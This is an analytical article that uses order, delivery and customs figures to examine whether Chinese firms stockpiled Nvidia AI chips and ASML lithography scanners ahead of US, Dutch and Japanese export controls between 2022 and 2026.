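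The requirement applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The October 2023 rule had let Nvidia preserve these features. After each earlier rule, Nvidia had kept selling to China by lowering the chip specifications that the rule limited. This time its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company could not reduce Hopper any further.

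Mobile World Live reported that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A group quoted by Fidelity argued that DeepSeek had probably broken the existing restrictions on supercomputers with the machine it used to train its V3 model.

The letter covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covered sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. ByteDance therefore could not have avoided this requirement by having H20s delivered to its data centre in Ireland, although Nikkei Asia writes that chips bought outside China are not subject to US export controls. ByteDance could still rent computing power from a foreign owner of the chips.

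### Matching the orders to the deliveries

In its fiscal quarter from 27 January to 27 April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter arrived on 9 April, according to its accounts. The table compares these deliveries with the reported orders. Nvidia's estimate of lost sales for the following quarter is from its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

| Source | Billions of dollars | What the figure covers |
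|---|---|---|
| The Information | At least 16 | Orders from Chinese companies, January to March |
| Nikkei Asia | More than 12 | Rush orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent |
| Nikkei Asia | "Several" | The part of those rush orders delivered before the ban |
| Nvidia | 4.6 | Deliveries, 27 January to 9 April |
| Nvidia | 2.5 | Sales it could not deliver by 27 April |
| Nvidia | About 8 | Expected loss of sales, 28 April to 27 July |

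The three Nvidia figures add up to $15.1 billion. They leave out deliveries in the first 26 days of January, which would add just under $1 billion at 2024's average pace and bring the total very close to The Information's $16 billion. This makes the reported orders credible, even though the figure came from only two anonymous sources. It does not prove them, because some of the chips delivered after 27 January must have been ordered in 2024, and the $8 billion is a forecast.

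Nikkei Asia's lower figure is also consistent with The Information's total, which included other buyers. The three companies asked Nvidia for about a million chips, which would cost $12 billion to $15 billion at eWeek's price of $12,000 to $15,000 each. Moomoo, an investment platform, gives a still higher figure of $18 billion in orders since the start of the year and attributes it to Nikkei Asia, but Nikkei Asia's article does not include it.

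At the same prices, Nvidia's $4.6 billion in sales would amount to about 310,000 to 380,000 chips. Even if all of them went to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the three companies received well under half of the million they had asked for.

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) reports revenue of $17.1 billion from customers billed in China and Hong Kong for the year to 26 January 2025, for all products, including gaming cards. The H20 orders were worth 94% of that, but the deliveries after 26 January were worth only 27%, about as much as an ordinary quarter's revenue. China revenue was $5.5 billion in the quarter to April, the same as in the previous quarter. If Nvidia had been able to ship the other $2.5 billion, and had billed it all in China, China revenue would have risen by 45% to a record $8 billion.

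An estimate of excess purchases also depends on whether it is based on orders or deliveries. If Nvidia made most of its $12 billion of 2024 H20 sales in the last three quarters, it sold about $4 billion per quarter. At that pace, it would have delivered about $3.2 billion between 27 January and 9 April. It delivered $1.4 billion more than that, and some of the difference was ordinary growth. But first-quarter orders exceeded the $4 billion pace by $12 billion.

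One much larger claim about deliveries is probably wrong. Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*, cites a report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips and sold some to its rivals. If these were all H20s, ByteDance would have owned about four-fifths of those Nvidia had sold since the launch. The figure would be more plausible if it included older chips or complete servers. ByteDance called the report untrue, according to Dataconomy (2025).

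### The write-down

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20 covered unsold inventory and materials it had agreed to buy. The charge was $1 billion below the April forecast because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said the H20 itself had no market outside China; customers elsewhere can buy much faster chips.

The charge is further evidence that the orders were real, because it shows that Nvidia had committed billions of dollars to meeting them. Kress said the written-off inventory and purchase commitments were tied to orders Nvidia had received before 9 April. Nvidia records these goods at cost, so they would have sold for considerably more than $4.5 billion. If an H20 cost a little under half its selling price to make, which is a guess, the charge would correspond to the $10.5 billion of sales that Nvidia said it had lost or would lose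 over the two quarters.

Most of the visible loss in 2025 fell on Nvidia, the seller, whereas in 2020 Huawei had to write off parts it had stockpiled and could not use. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager, told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia had been "a little blindsided". But an executive at a company that supplies ByteDance and Alibaba told Nikkei Asia that the two buyers were very calm and still planned to build as many data centres that year as before.

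### DeepSeek or fear of a ban

News outlets explained the $16 billion in orders differently. The Information described them as coming ahead of a potential US ban, while The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* pointed to demand for DeepSeek's models. In February, the day after the Reuters report, McKenna (2025) wrote in Fortune that Chinese companies might be stocking up in case President Trump imposed more restrictions.

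The anonymous sources may also have had reasons to prefer one explanation. In February, investors worried that DeepSeek's efficient models would reduce demand for chips, so anyone who sold chips or servers had an interest in saying the opposite. In April, Chinese technology companies had an interest in appearing well prepared. One executive told Nikkei Asia that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling H20s because the chip was legal and performed well.

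Demand created by DeepSeek's R1 cannot explain the preparations in 2024, because the model had not come out. It also does not easily explain the size of the orders. To put a million chips to use in the first five months of 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have had to install them 2.4 times as fast as all of Nvidia's Chinese customers had bought H20s in 2024. Demand for computing may well have grown that quickly, but the buildings and electricity for the chips take longer to arrange. Nikkei Asia's source described the million chips as roughly a full year's supply, which the companies wanted as soon as possible. Fear of losing access explains that urgency better than demand does.

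However, Tencent and Alibaba evidently also wanted chips to use immediately. Fear of export restrictions alone does not explain why H20s were scarce in March, or why the two companies would have bought chips from a rival, if Caijing was right that they did.

DeepSeek's popularity also made stockpiling cheaper, because companies could use H20s profitably as soon as they arrived. In the earlier example of a $12,000 chip, buying early became worthwhile at a 9% risk of a ban, down from 24%, so a company that thought a ban was fairly unlikely could still sensibly order a year's supply.

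Most likely, demand after DeepSeek released R1 started the surge in orders in early 2025, and fear of a ban made the orders much larger and more urgent. Delivery figures can't confirm this. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so most of the H20s that arrived by 9 April must have been in production before R1 came out, based on what Nvidia and its customers expected in late 2024. Either motive would also have led customers to take every chip available.

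Knowing when the buyers installed their chips would give better evidence of stockpiling. Chips still in boxes months after delivery would point clearly to it, though quick installation would not rule it out. Comparing each company's requested delivery dates with its construction plans would help even more, because it would show how many chips the company wanted delivered before it had space to install them.

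Rental prices could also help show whether companies bought H20s to meet current needs or to prepare for a ban. If companies were short of computing power, rental and purchase prices for the H20 in China should have risen together. If they were mainly worried about a ban, purchase prices should have risen more, because a rented chip protects the customer from a ban only until the lease ends.

### What the letter stopped

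The letter prevented about $10.5 billion of sales over two quarters, or roughly 700,000 to 875,000 chips at the prices eWeek reported. Some of those sales became possible again when the government reversed its position in July 2025.

The lack of a grace period mattered because Nvidia was about to ship much faster. It had delivered about $64 million worth of H20s a day since late January, but would have needed to ship about $132 million a day to deliver the remaining $2.5 billion in the last 19 days of the quarter. Companies often ship more at the end of a quarter, but the increase also fits with the new supplies promised for mid-April in the H3C notice. At $132 million a day, a 31-day grace period, like the one BIS originally set in October 2023, would have allowed Nvidia to ship another $4.1 billion worth, nearly as much as it had delivered since 27 January.

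If the government had sent the letter ten weeks earlier, at the end of January, when news of possible limits appeared, it would have stopped more than $4 billion of the $4.6 billion in deliveries. The delay let in about as many chips as a one-month grace period would have. An earlier letter would not have affected the roughly one million H20s that Chinese companies bought in 2024, or the H100s and H800s they had acquired before that. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still depended on those older chips for training.

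## Chip buying after US sales reopened in July 2025

In July 2025, three months after stopping sales of the H20, the US government agreed to allow them again. Chinese companies bought almost none, mainly because their own government discouraged it. They had reasons to buy quickly, since they had received only about a third of the H20s they had ordered that spring and had seen how suddenly Washington could end sales.

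### The H20 returns

Nvidia said in mid-July that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. The company expected strong demand. Reuters reported later that month that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock. In August, President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

The Chinese government intervened before many chips had shipped. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and in August several news organisations reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid it.

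Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to 27 July. It sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, although its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said the chip had no market there. The sale helped Nvidia reverse $180 million of its earlier H20 write-down. By late October, H20 sales under the new licences had reached only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's quarterly filing. That is roughly 3,300 to 4,200 chips at prices reported in early 2025. Nvidia was delivering $64 million worth of H20s a day at that time.

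Kress told investors that large orders had not come because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). So pressure from Beijing may be only part of the explanation. Some companies already had H20s from the spring, and others may have been waiting for a better chip.

*Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies also showed little interest that year in the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia product that met US limits, because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful chips. American importers similarly put off buying Mexican goods before a tariff cut. But the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the Chinese regulator had told companies to stop buying the RTX 6000D, so it is hard to tell how much they were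 waiting for better chips and how much they were obeying the regulator.

### What the H200 rule allows

According to the legal news site JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell its rival MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its processing score is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

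The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X falls just under both limits. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia could not design a new one to fit the limits, as it had done under earlier rules with the A800 and H20.

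An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- **Volume:** The total processing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of what it has shipped to US customers in the same model since that model's launch.
- **Supply:** The sale must not delay US orders for any of its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from them.
- **Users:** The buyer cannot be a military user, must screen its customers and must disclose which Chinese companies will use the chips remotely.
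- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The testing condition also lets the government collect the 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the condition requires Nvidia to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government at the same time raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips when they enter the country.

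### Two million orders and tens of thousands of deliveries

Chinese companies rushed to order the H200. At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that they had ordered more than 2 million chips for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Those orders were worth at least $54 billion, more than three times the H20 orders of early 2025.

Beijing again obstructed imports. In mid-January, as the US rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

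By May the United States had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each purchase also needed permission from China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The first sizeable deliveries came only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

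By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. These figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| | H200 chips | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026 | More than 2 million | Reuters, December 2025 |
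| US licences | Up to about 1 million | Ten buyers, at up to 100,000 each (Tom's Hardware) |
| Expected Chinese approvals | Possibly fewer than 200,000 | The Information, July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Nvidia's sales, 27 July to 25 October 2026 | About 89,000 | $2.4 billion in revenue, at $27,000 each |
| Deliveries to mainland companies | About 10,000 each for several companies | AsiaOne |

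Kress, who became interim chief executive in November 2026, gave the $2.4 billion figure, which covers all licensed Hopper products, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It is only 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. It averages $26 million a day, well under half the pace of H20 deliveries before the April 2025 ban. But 89,000 H200s have the same total processing score as almost 600,000 H20s, more than Nvidia delivered in that earlier rush.

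Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would bring in about $16 billion, and Nvidia had reported nothing close to that in sales to China. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. If so, the largest store of chips in this episode is Nvidia's unsold inventory, which Chinese companies cannot count on getting.

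On 17 November, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why, but Nvidia had little reason to send more while so many of these products were waiting. Nvidia also assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China in its $130 billion revenue forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast alone is weak evidence of a halt, because Nvidia assumed the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth of these processors to China.

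Prices suggest that Chinese companies still wanted the H200. By the end of October, unofficial dealers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip server, three times the price a year earlier. The eight chips alone would cost $216,000 at the price Reuters reported in December. The rest of the server accounts for some of the difference, but dealers could hardly ask this much if buyers could freely import the chips in Hong Kong.

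### A rush for a weaker card

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were rushing to buy the RTX PRO 5500, a new Nvidia workstation graphics card that complies with the US limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million, worth over $35 billion, and orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

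Nvidia reportedly told its partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. If that applied to all 6 million cards requested, Chinese customers would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs, so the orders are a poor measure of how many cards the companies would buy.

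Reuters' sources said the companies wanted the cards because computing capacity was scarce and they had become less hopeful that Washington would allow better chips. Fear of a ban may also have contributed. The companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference (running trained models). Stan adds that two of the sources expected Nvidia to devote much of its TSMC capacity to its next data-centre platform from 2027, which would make the cards harder to get even without new restrictions. Commercial deliveries were due to begin only in the first quarter of 2027.

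### Why Beijing held its companies back

A company deciding whether to buy early considers its own costs. Its government may also count the harm to domestic chipmakers, which lose a sale and some of the experience that would help them improve. In the earlier example of a $12,000 chip, suppose the government values each lost domestic sale at $5,000. For the government, the total cost of buying early rises from $2,400 to $7,400, and the cut-off risk needed to justify it rises from 24% to 74%. At a 50% risk, the company would want to buy and the government would want to stop it.

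The best evidence that Beijing was protecting its chipmakers is that it treated training and inference differently. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips are a better substitute for imports in inference than in training, so domestic makers would lose the most sales to imports there. The policy also fits Bahel's finding that a large reserve weakens the incentive to develop a replacement.

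American officials gave Beijing another reason to worry about dependence. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a press release on the H200 rule that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

There is also some evidence that security concerns led China to limit imports. In July 2025, the regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, but members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. The H200 rule could add to the suspicion because every shipment passes through the United States for testing. However, a government convinced that the United States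 could disable the H200 would be unlikely to let ByteDance and Tencent train models on it. Security concerns therefore explain a ban on government use better than a limit on commercial imports.

The main evidence that Beijing used chip purchases as bargaining leverage is the timing. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and within months Washington offered a much more powerful chip. AsiaOne reports that the change followed trade negotiations between the two countries. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for the change for months, and Beijing kept restricting imports after the better offer. Beijing may have been holding out for more, but protecting domestic chipmakers explains the continued restrictions without assuming a hidden bargaining plan.

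Beijing's restraint leaves China with fewer foreign chips in reserve, and so more exposed if sales stop. Tom's Hardware reported that officials tried to limit dependence by keeping most of each company's allowance off the mainland and directing buyers to Hong Kong. The US rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia, but US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong is therefore the main place that satisfies both governments, but it lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

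### Whether the volume limits prevent stockpiling

The 50% limit restricts the total number of chips exported to China, but it does little to prevent a rush. If US customers had received 1 million H200s by the time Nvidia applied for a licence, Nvidia could export 500,000 to China all at once. The limit does not depend on how many chips a buyer already has or how soon it will install new ones. As American customers move to newer models, the limit for the H200 will stop growing. Chinese companies would then share a fixed quota, which gives each a reason to buy before its rivals do.

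The reported allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company is generous. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could together buy up to 300,000 H200s, which would have the processing power of 2 million H20s, twice the year's supply they asked for in early 2025. The gain for inference would be smaller, because the H200's memory is only about 20% faster than the H20's.

The supply condition could be a stronger check. Kress told investors in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out" (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), and factory lines that make H200s could instead make newer chips for American customers. If BIS applies the condition strictly, Nvidia can sell China the H200s it has already made but can make few new ones for China. That would have limited the rush of late 2025 to about 700,000 chips, against orders for more than 2 million. The rule also keeps a presumption of denial for transfers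 between companies within China, so a buyer can't count on selling its surplus to a rival.

Beijing has so far restricted purchases more tightly than any of these limits would, so the US rule has not yet been needed to prevent a rush of buying.

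## Chipmaking tools bought ahead of US, Dutch and Japanese controls

The Chinese government held back purchases of the H200 largely to protect domestic chipmakers. Those chipmakers still depend on foreign machines, and they have bought them on a much larger scale than Chinese buyers have bought AI chips. The five leading foreign toolmakers are ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In 2024 they sold China about $38 billion of equipment, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. That is more than twice the $17.1 billion in revenue that Nvidia received for all its products from customers billed in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2025.

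### What one scanner can make

ASML makes nearly all the world's advanced lithography machines, also called scanners. The Dutch government has never let it ship its best scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China. The most advanced scanners Chinese companies have been able to buy are immersion DUV machines, which focus deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water.

ASML's NXT:1980i, the model China has bought most, can print lines down to 38 nanometres wide. To print finer patterns, a factory can print half the lines, then run the wafer through again to print the other half in the gaps. This method, called multi-patterning, works only if the two passes line up almost perfectly. The NXT:1980i aligns them to within 2.5 nanometres, even when different machines do the two passes, so SMIC can use such scanners to make 7-nanometre chips. TrendForce notes that multi-patterning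 lowers yields, slows production and raises costs, but that China could still make enough chips this way to advance its AI industry.

An immersion scanner sells for close to $90 million, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The same money would buy 7,500 H20s at $12,000 each. If, for illustration, the scanner exposes 3,000 wafers a day, and each wafer passes through it 40 times and yields 25 working AI dies, it can fully pattern 75 wafers a day, or about 620,000 dies in a working year of 330 days. It can run for well over ten years. The comparison overstates what the scanner alone can produce, because a factory needs many other costly machines to finish those dies, but the gap would remain large even after a generous allowance for their cost.

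In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) conclude that China's several hundred DUV machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end dies in 2026 for Huawei to package into AI chips.

Scanners also cost little to hold relative to their price. In the earlier example, keeping a $12,000 chip for six months cost 20% of its price, mostly because better chips came out. The NXT:1980i is about a decade old and still sells for tens of millions of euros. If interest and lost value come to 10% a year, holding a $90 million scanner for a year costs $9 million. If going without it would cost a factory $60 million in lost output, buying a year early is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above 15%. The threshold may be lower, since one missing scanner can hold up a whole production line.

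### Three governments, three timetables

On 7 October 2022, along with its restrictions on AI chips, BIS imposed a licence requirement on American tools for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The tool controls took effect the same day. ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep supplying those factories, because at that time US law generally covered a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than a quarter of its value.

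The United States therefore had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to write their own rules. The three governments reached an agreement in late January 2023. Soon afterwards, SemiAnalysis described it as still verbal and, for lithography, limited to immersion machines, with no mention of which older models it would cover.

Japan announced on 31 March 2023 that it would require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the rule took effect on 23 July. The Dutch government outlined its plan on 8 March and published its rule on 30 June, and the rule took effect on 1 September. The Dutch rule covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, but not the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

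The Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping some of the newer models to China after September, until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked one of these licences, for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers.

In October 2023 BIS went further than the Dutch rule published in June by abolishing the minimum American content needed for US controls to apply to certain lithography systems, the South China Morning Post reported. From 17 November ASML needed American permission to send an NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, though it could still supply other factories. The Dutch government added both models to its own control list on 7 September 2024, one day after announcing the change. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said technological developments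 had increased the security risks of exporting these machines, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*.

The table measures the allied lag from the day the American control took effect to the day the allied one did.

| Equipment | US control in force | Allied control in force | Allied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 kinds of tool (Japan) | 7 October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 289 days |
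| NXT:2000i and newer (Netherlands) | 7 October 2022 | 1 September 2023 | 329 days |
| The same, counting ASML's licences | 7 October 2022 | 1 January 2024 | 451 days |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i (Netherlands) | 17 November 2023 | 7 September 2024 | 295 days |

The first three lags are between rules that restricted different things, since the American rule of 2022 did not restrict Dutch scanners. They measure how long a Chinese factory could keep buying from Japan or the Netherlands after losing its American suppliers. The last lag is between more similar rules, but it mattered only for factories that the American rule did not cover.

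The Netherlands followed later US controls more quickly. BIS tightened its tool controls again on 2 December 2024, and the Netherlands extended its licensing to more measuring and inspection machines 120 days later, on 1 April 2025.

These figures understate how long buyers had to prepare. In July 2022, almost 18 months before the last licences for the newer models expired, Bloomberg reported that American officials were pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling immersion scanners to China.

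Controls on servicing also lagged. Fortune (2024) reported that after October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but its Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines, which annoyed American rivals.

### What customs offices and toolmakers recorded

Chinese customs data show that imports of chipmaking tools jumped around the 2023 deadlines. The Financial Times calculated that China imported almost $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, 70% more than a year earlier. Japan's rule took effect that July. In December, the last month of ASML's licences, imports of lithography machines from the Netherlands were about $1.1 billion, roughly eleven times as much as in December 2022, according to Bloomberg.

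Bloomberg put China's imports of chipmaking machinery at almost $40 billion for 2023, up 14% but below the 2021 record. Imports grew more in 2024, reaching almost $26 billion in the first seven months, more than in the same months of any earlier year. The industry association SEMI, which counts equipment sales instead of customs declarations, reported that China's spending rose from $36.6 billion in 2023 to $49.6 billion in 2024.

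ASML's quarterly results give the share of its machine sales that went to China. The last column is that share multiplied by total machine sales, in billions of euros.

| Quarter | ASML's system sales | China's share | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 5.3 | 8% | 0.4 |
| April–June 2023 | 5.6 | 24% | 1.3 |
| July–September 2023 | 5.3 | 46% | 2.4 |
| October–December 2023 | 5.7 | 39% | 2.2 |
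| January–March 2024 | 4.0 | 49% | 1.9 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.8 | 49% | 2.3 |
| July–September 2024 | 5.9 | 47% | 2.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 7.1 | 27% | 1.9 |

China's share of sales can be misleading because it also depends on how much other customers buy. It rose from 39% to 49% at the start of 2024, even though sales to China fell, because other customers cut their purchases more sharply. Measured in euros, sales to China rose fastest in mid-2023, just before and after the Dutch rule took effect, and peaked in the quarter when the Netherlands restricted the NXT:1980i.

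China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). Its share fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

China's share of revenue followed a similar pattern at Tokyo Electron, which makes machines for coating, etching and cleaning wafers. It was about 39% in April–June 2023, the last full quarter before Japan's rule took effect, about 50% a year later, and about 41% in the quarter after that. If Chinese buyers had only been rushing to beat the July 2023 deadline, sales would have slumped afterwards, so most of what Tokyo Electron was selling in China must have been outside the rule or licensed.

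### Postponed orders and older chips

In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), Sander Tordoir, an economist at the centre, attributed the 2023 surge in China's imports from the Netherlands to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

ASML gave a different explanation in October 2023, telling investors that it had met less than half of Chinese demand over the previous two years because the worldwide chip shortage had left it with more orders than it could fill. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML sent machines to Chinese customers who had been waiting since 2022 or earlier.

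ASML's sales figures fit this account quite well. The company sold China about €2.2 billion of systems in each of 2021 and 2022. If that met half of demand, Chinese companies wanted about €1.1 billion of machines a quarter and were still owed about €4.4 billion worth at the end of 2022. Clearing that backlog and meeting the same demand for the next seven quarters would have required about €12 billion of sales. ASML's actual sales to China from January 2023 to September 2024 were a little over €13 billion. On these assumptions, only about a tenth of these sales were excess purchases, and less if demand was growing.

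Some of the delayed orders in the backlog may still have been precautionary. Chinese companies had watched the United States cut off Huawei in 2020, and some may have ordered more scanners than they needed in 2022 in case they were cut off too.

ASML also said that its Chinese customers were mainly making older kinds of chip. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) reported that the company expected to keep shipping machines for "mature and mid-critical nodes". China was building many factories for these older chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment and were in short supply worldwide in 2021.

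The models China bought support ASML on this point. In an October 2026 report, the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) counts only 28 scanners of the newer kinds in China: 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i. At $90 million each, they would cost $2.5 billion, about half of what ASML sold to China in the second half of 2023. Some of the 28 probably arrived before then. So at least half of the sales in those six months were machines the September 2023 rule did not restrict.

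That is weaker evidence of innocent purposes than ASML's description suggests, because a factory can later use an NXT:1980i for multi-patterning. Buyers who expected the controls to cover older models, as they did a year later, also had reason to stock up on these machines.

The backlog explains China's 2025 purchases much less well. By late 2024 ASML had caught up with its old orders and told investors to expect around 20% of the next year's revenue to come from China. China's actual share of system sales was 33%, or about €8 billion, compared with about €5 billion at 20%. The extra €3 billion may reflect the memory-chip boom, which surprised the whole industry, as well as fear of another cut-off. The purchases came too late to be a rush to beat the Dutch rule of September 2024, because every NXT:1980i already needed a licence.

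### CXMT and YMTC

Two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, probably account for a good part of the recent purchases. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off.

Nikkei Asia reported in early 2024 that CXMT had ordered and received American and Japanese machines suitable for making and testing HBM. CXMT had reason to hurry that year because the 2022 US rule covered tools for more advanced DRAM, and many observers expected BIS to add the company to the Entity List in its next round of controls. That round came in December 2024. It restricted more tools and added roughly 140 companies to the list, but not CXMT.

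No public count exists of the machines CXMT bought in 2024, but it was certainly using many of them. Its output rose from around 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to around 200,000 by the end of 2024, according to industry estimates. Nearly tripling production would have required many tools whether or not CXMT feared a ban.

The evidence of storage is better for 2026. The Financial Times reported in September that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough ASML machines for their next three years of expansion, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* gives the same figure. A three-year supply would include machines for factory lines that won't open until 2028, which count as stockpiled.

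Neither account gives the number of scanners, and the "three years" figure depends on how fast the companies plan to grow. If they double the pace of construction, the same machines will last 18 months.

YMTC may also have stockpiled more of some tools than others. It has been on the Entity List since December 2022, so it needs a licence for American etching and deposition machines, which its many-layered chips depend on heavily. Dutch scanners are of little use to it without the tools for the other steps.

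### How many scanners China has

The CTS study estimates that China had 343 immersion DUV scanners at the start of 2026, including 270 NXT:1980i models (reported in Shilov, 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). According to WinFuture, Chinese companies bought about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion.

On those figures, over half of the immersion scanners China has acquired since 2012 arrived in two years. The price works out at about €65 million each, which is reasonable for an older model, and their total price is about two-thirds of ASML's revenue from system sales to China in 2024 and 2025. ASML does not publish sales by model and country, so outsiders cannot check the count.

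The figure of 90 scanners for China may be somewhat high. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's output of immersion scanners at about 130 a year. If China took 90 of one model, all the chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the United States and Europe would have been left with about 40, which seems low even though they were also buying EUV machines.

The 343 are deliveries since 2012. WinFuture reports that it is unclear how many of the more capable models still run. (It gives their number as 296, but the models it lists add up to 298.) Press coverage has often blurred the difference between delivered, running and stored:

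- Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) describes China as hiding the machines in warehouses, a claim missing from WinFuture's fuller account of the same study.
- @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, a pseudonymous specialist's essay, has an estimated 350 in operation. This is so close to the number delivered that it leaves almost no room for stored or retired machines.
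- TechPowerUp reported a much larger figure in 2023, about 1,400, from an interview with ASML's China president. It includes measuring machines and simpler scanners.

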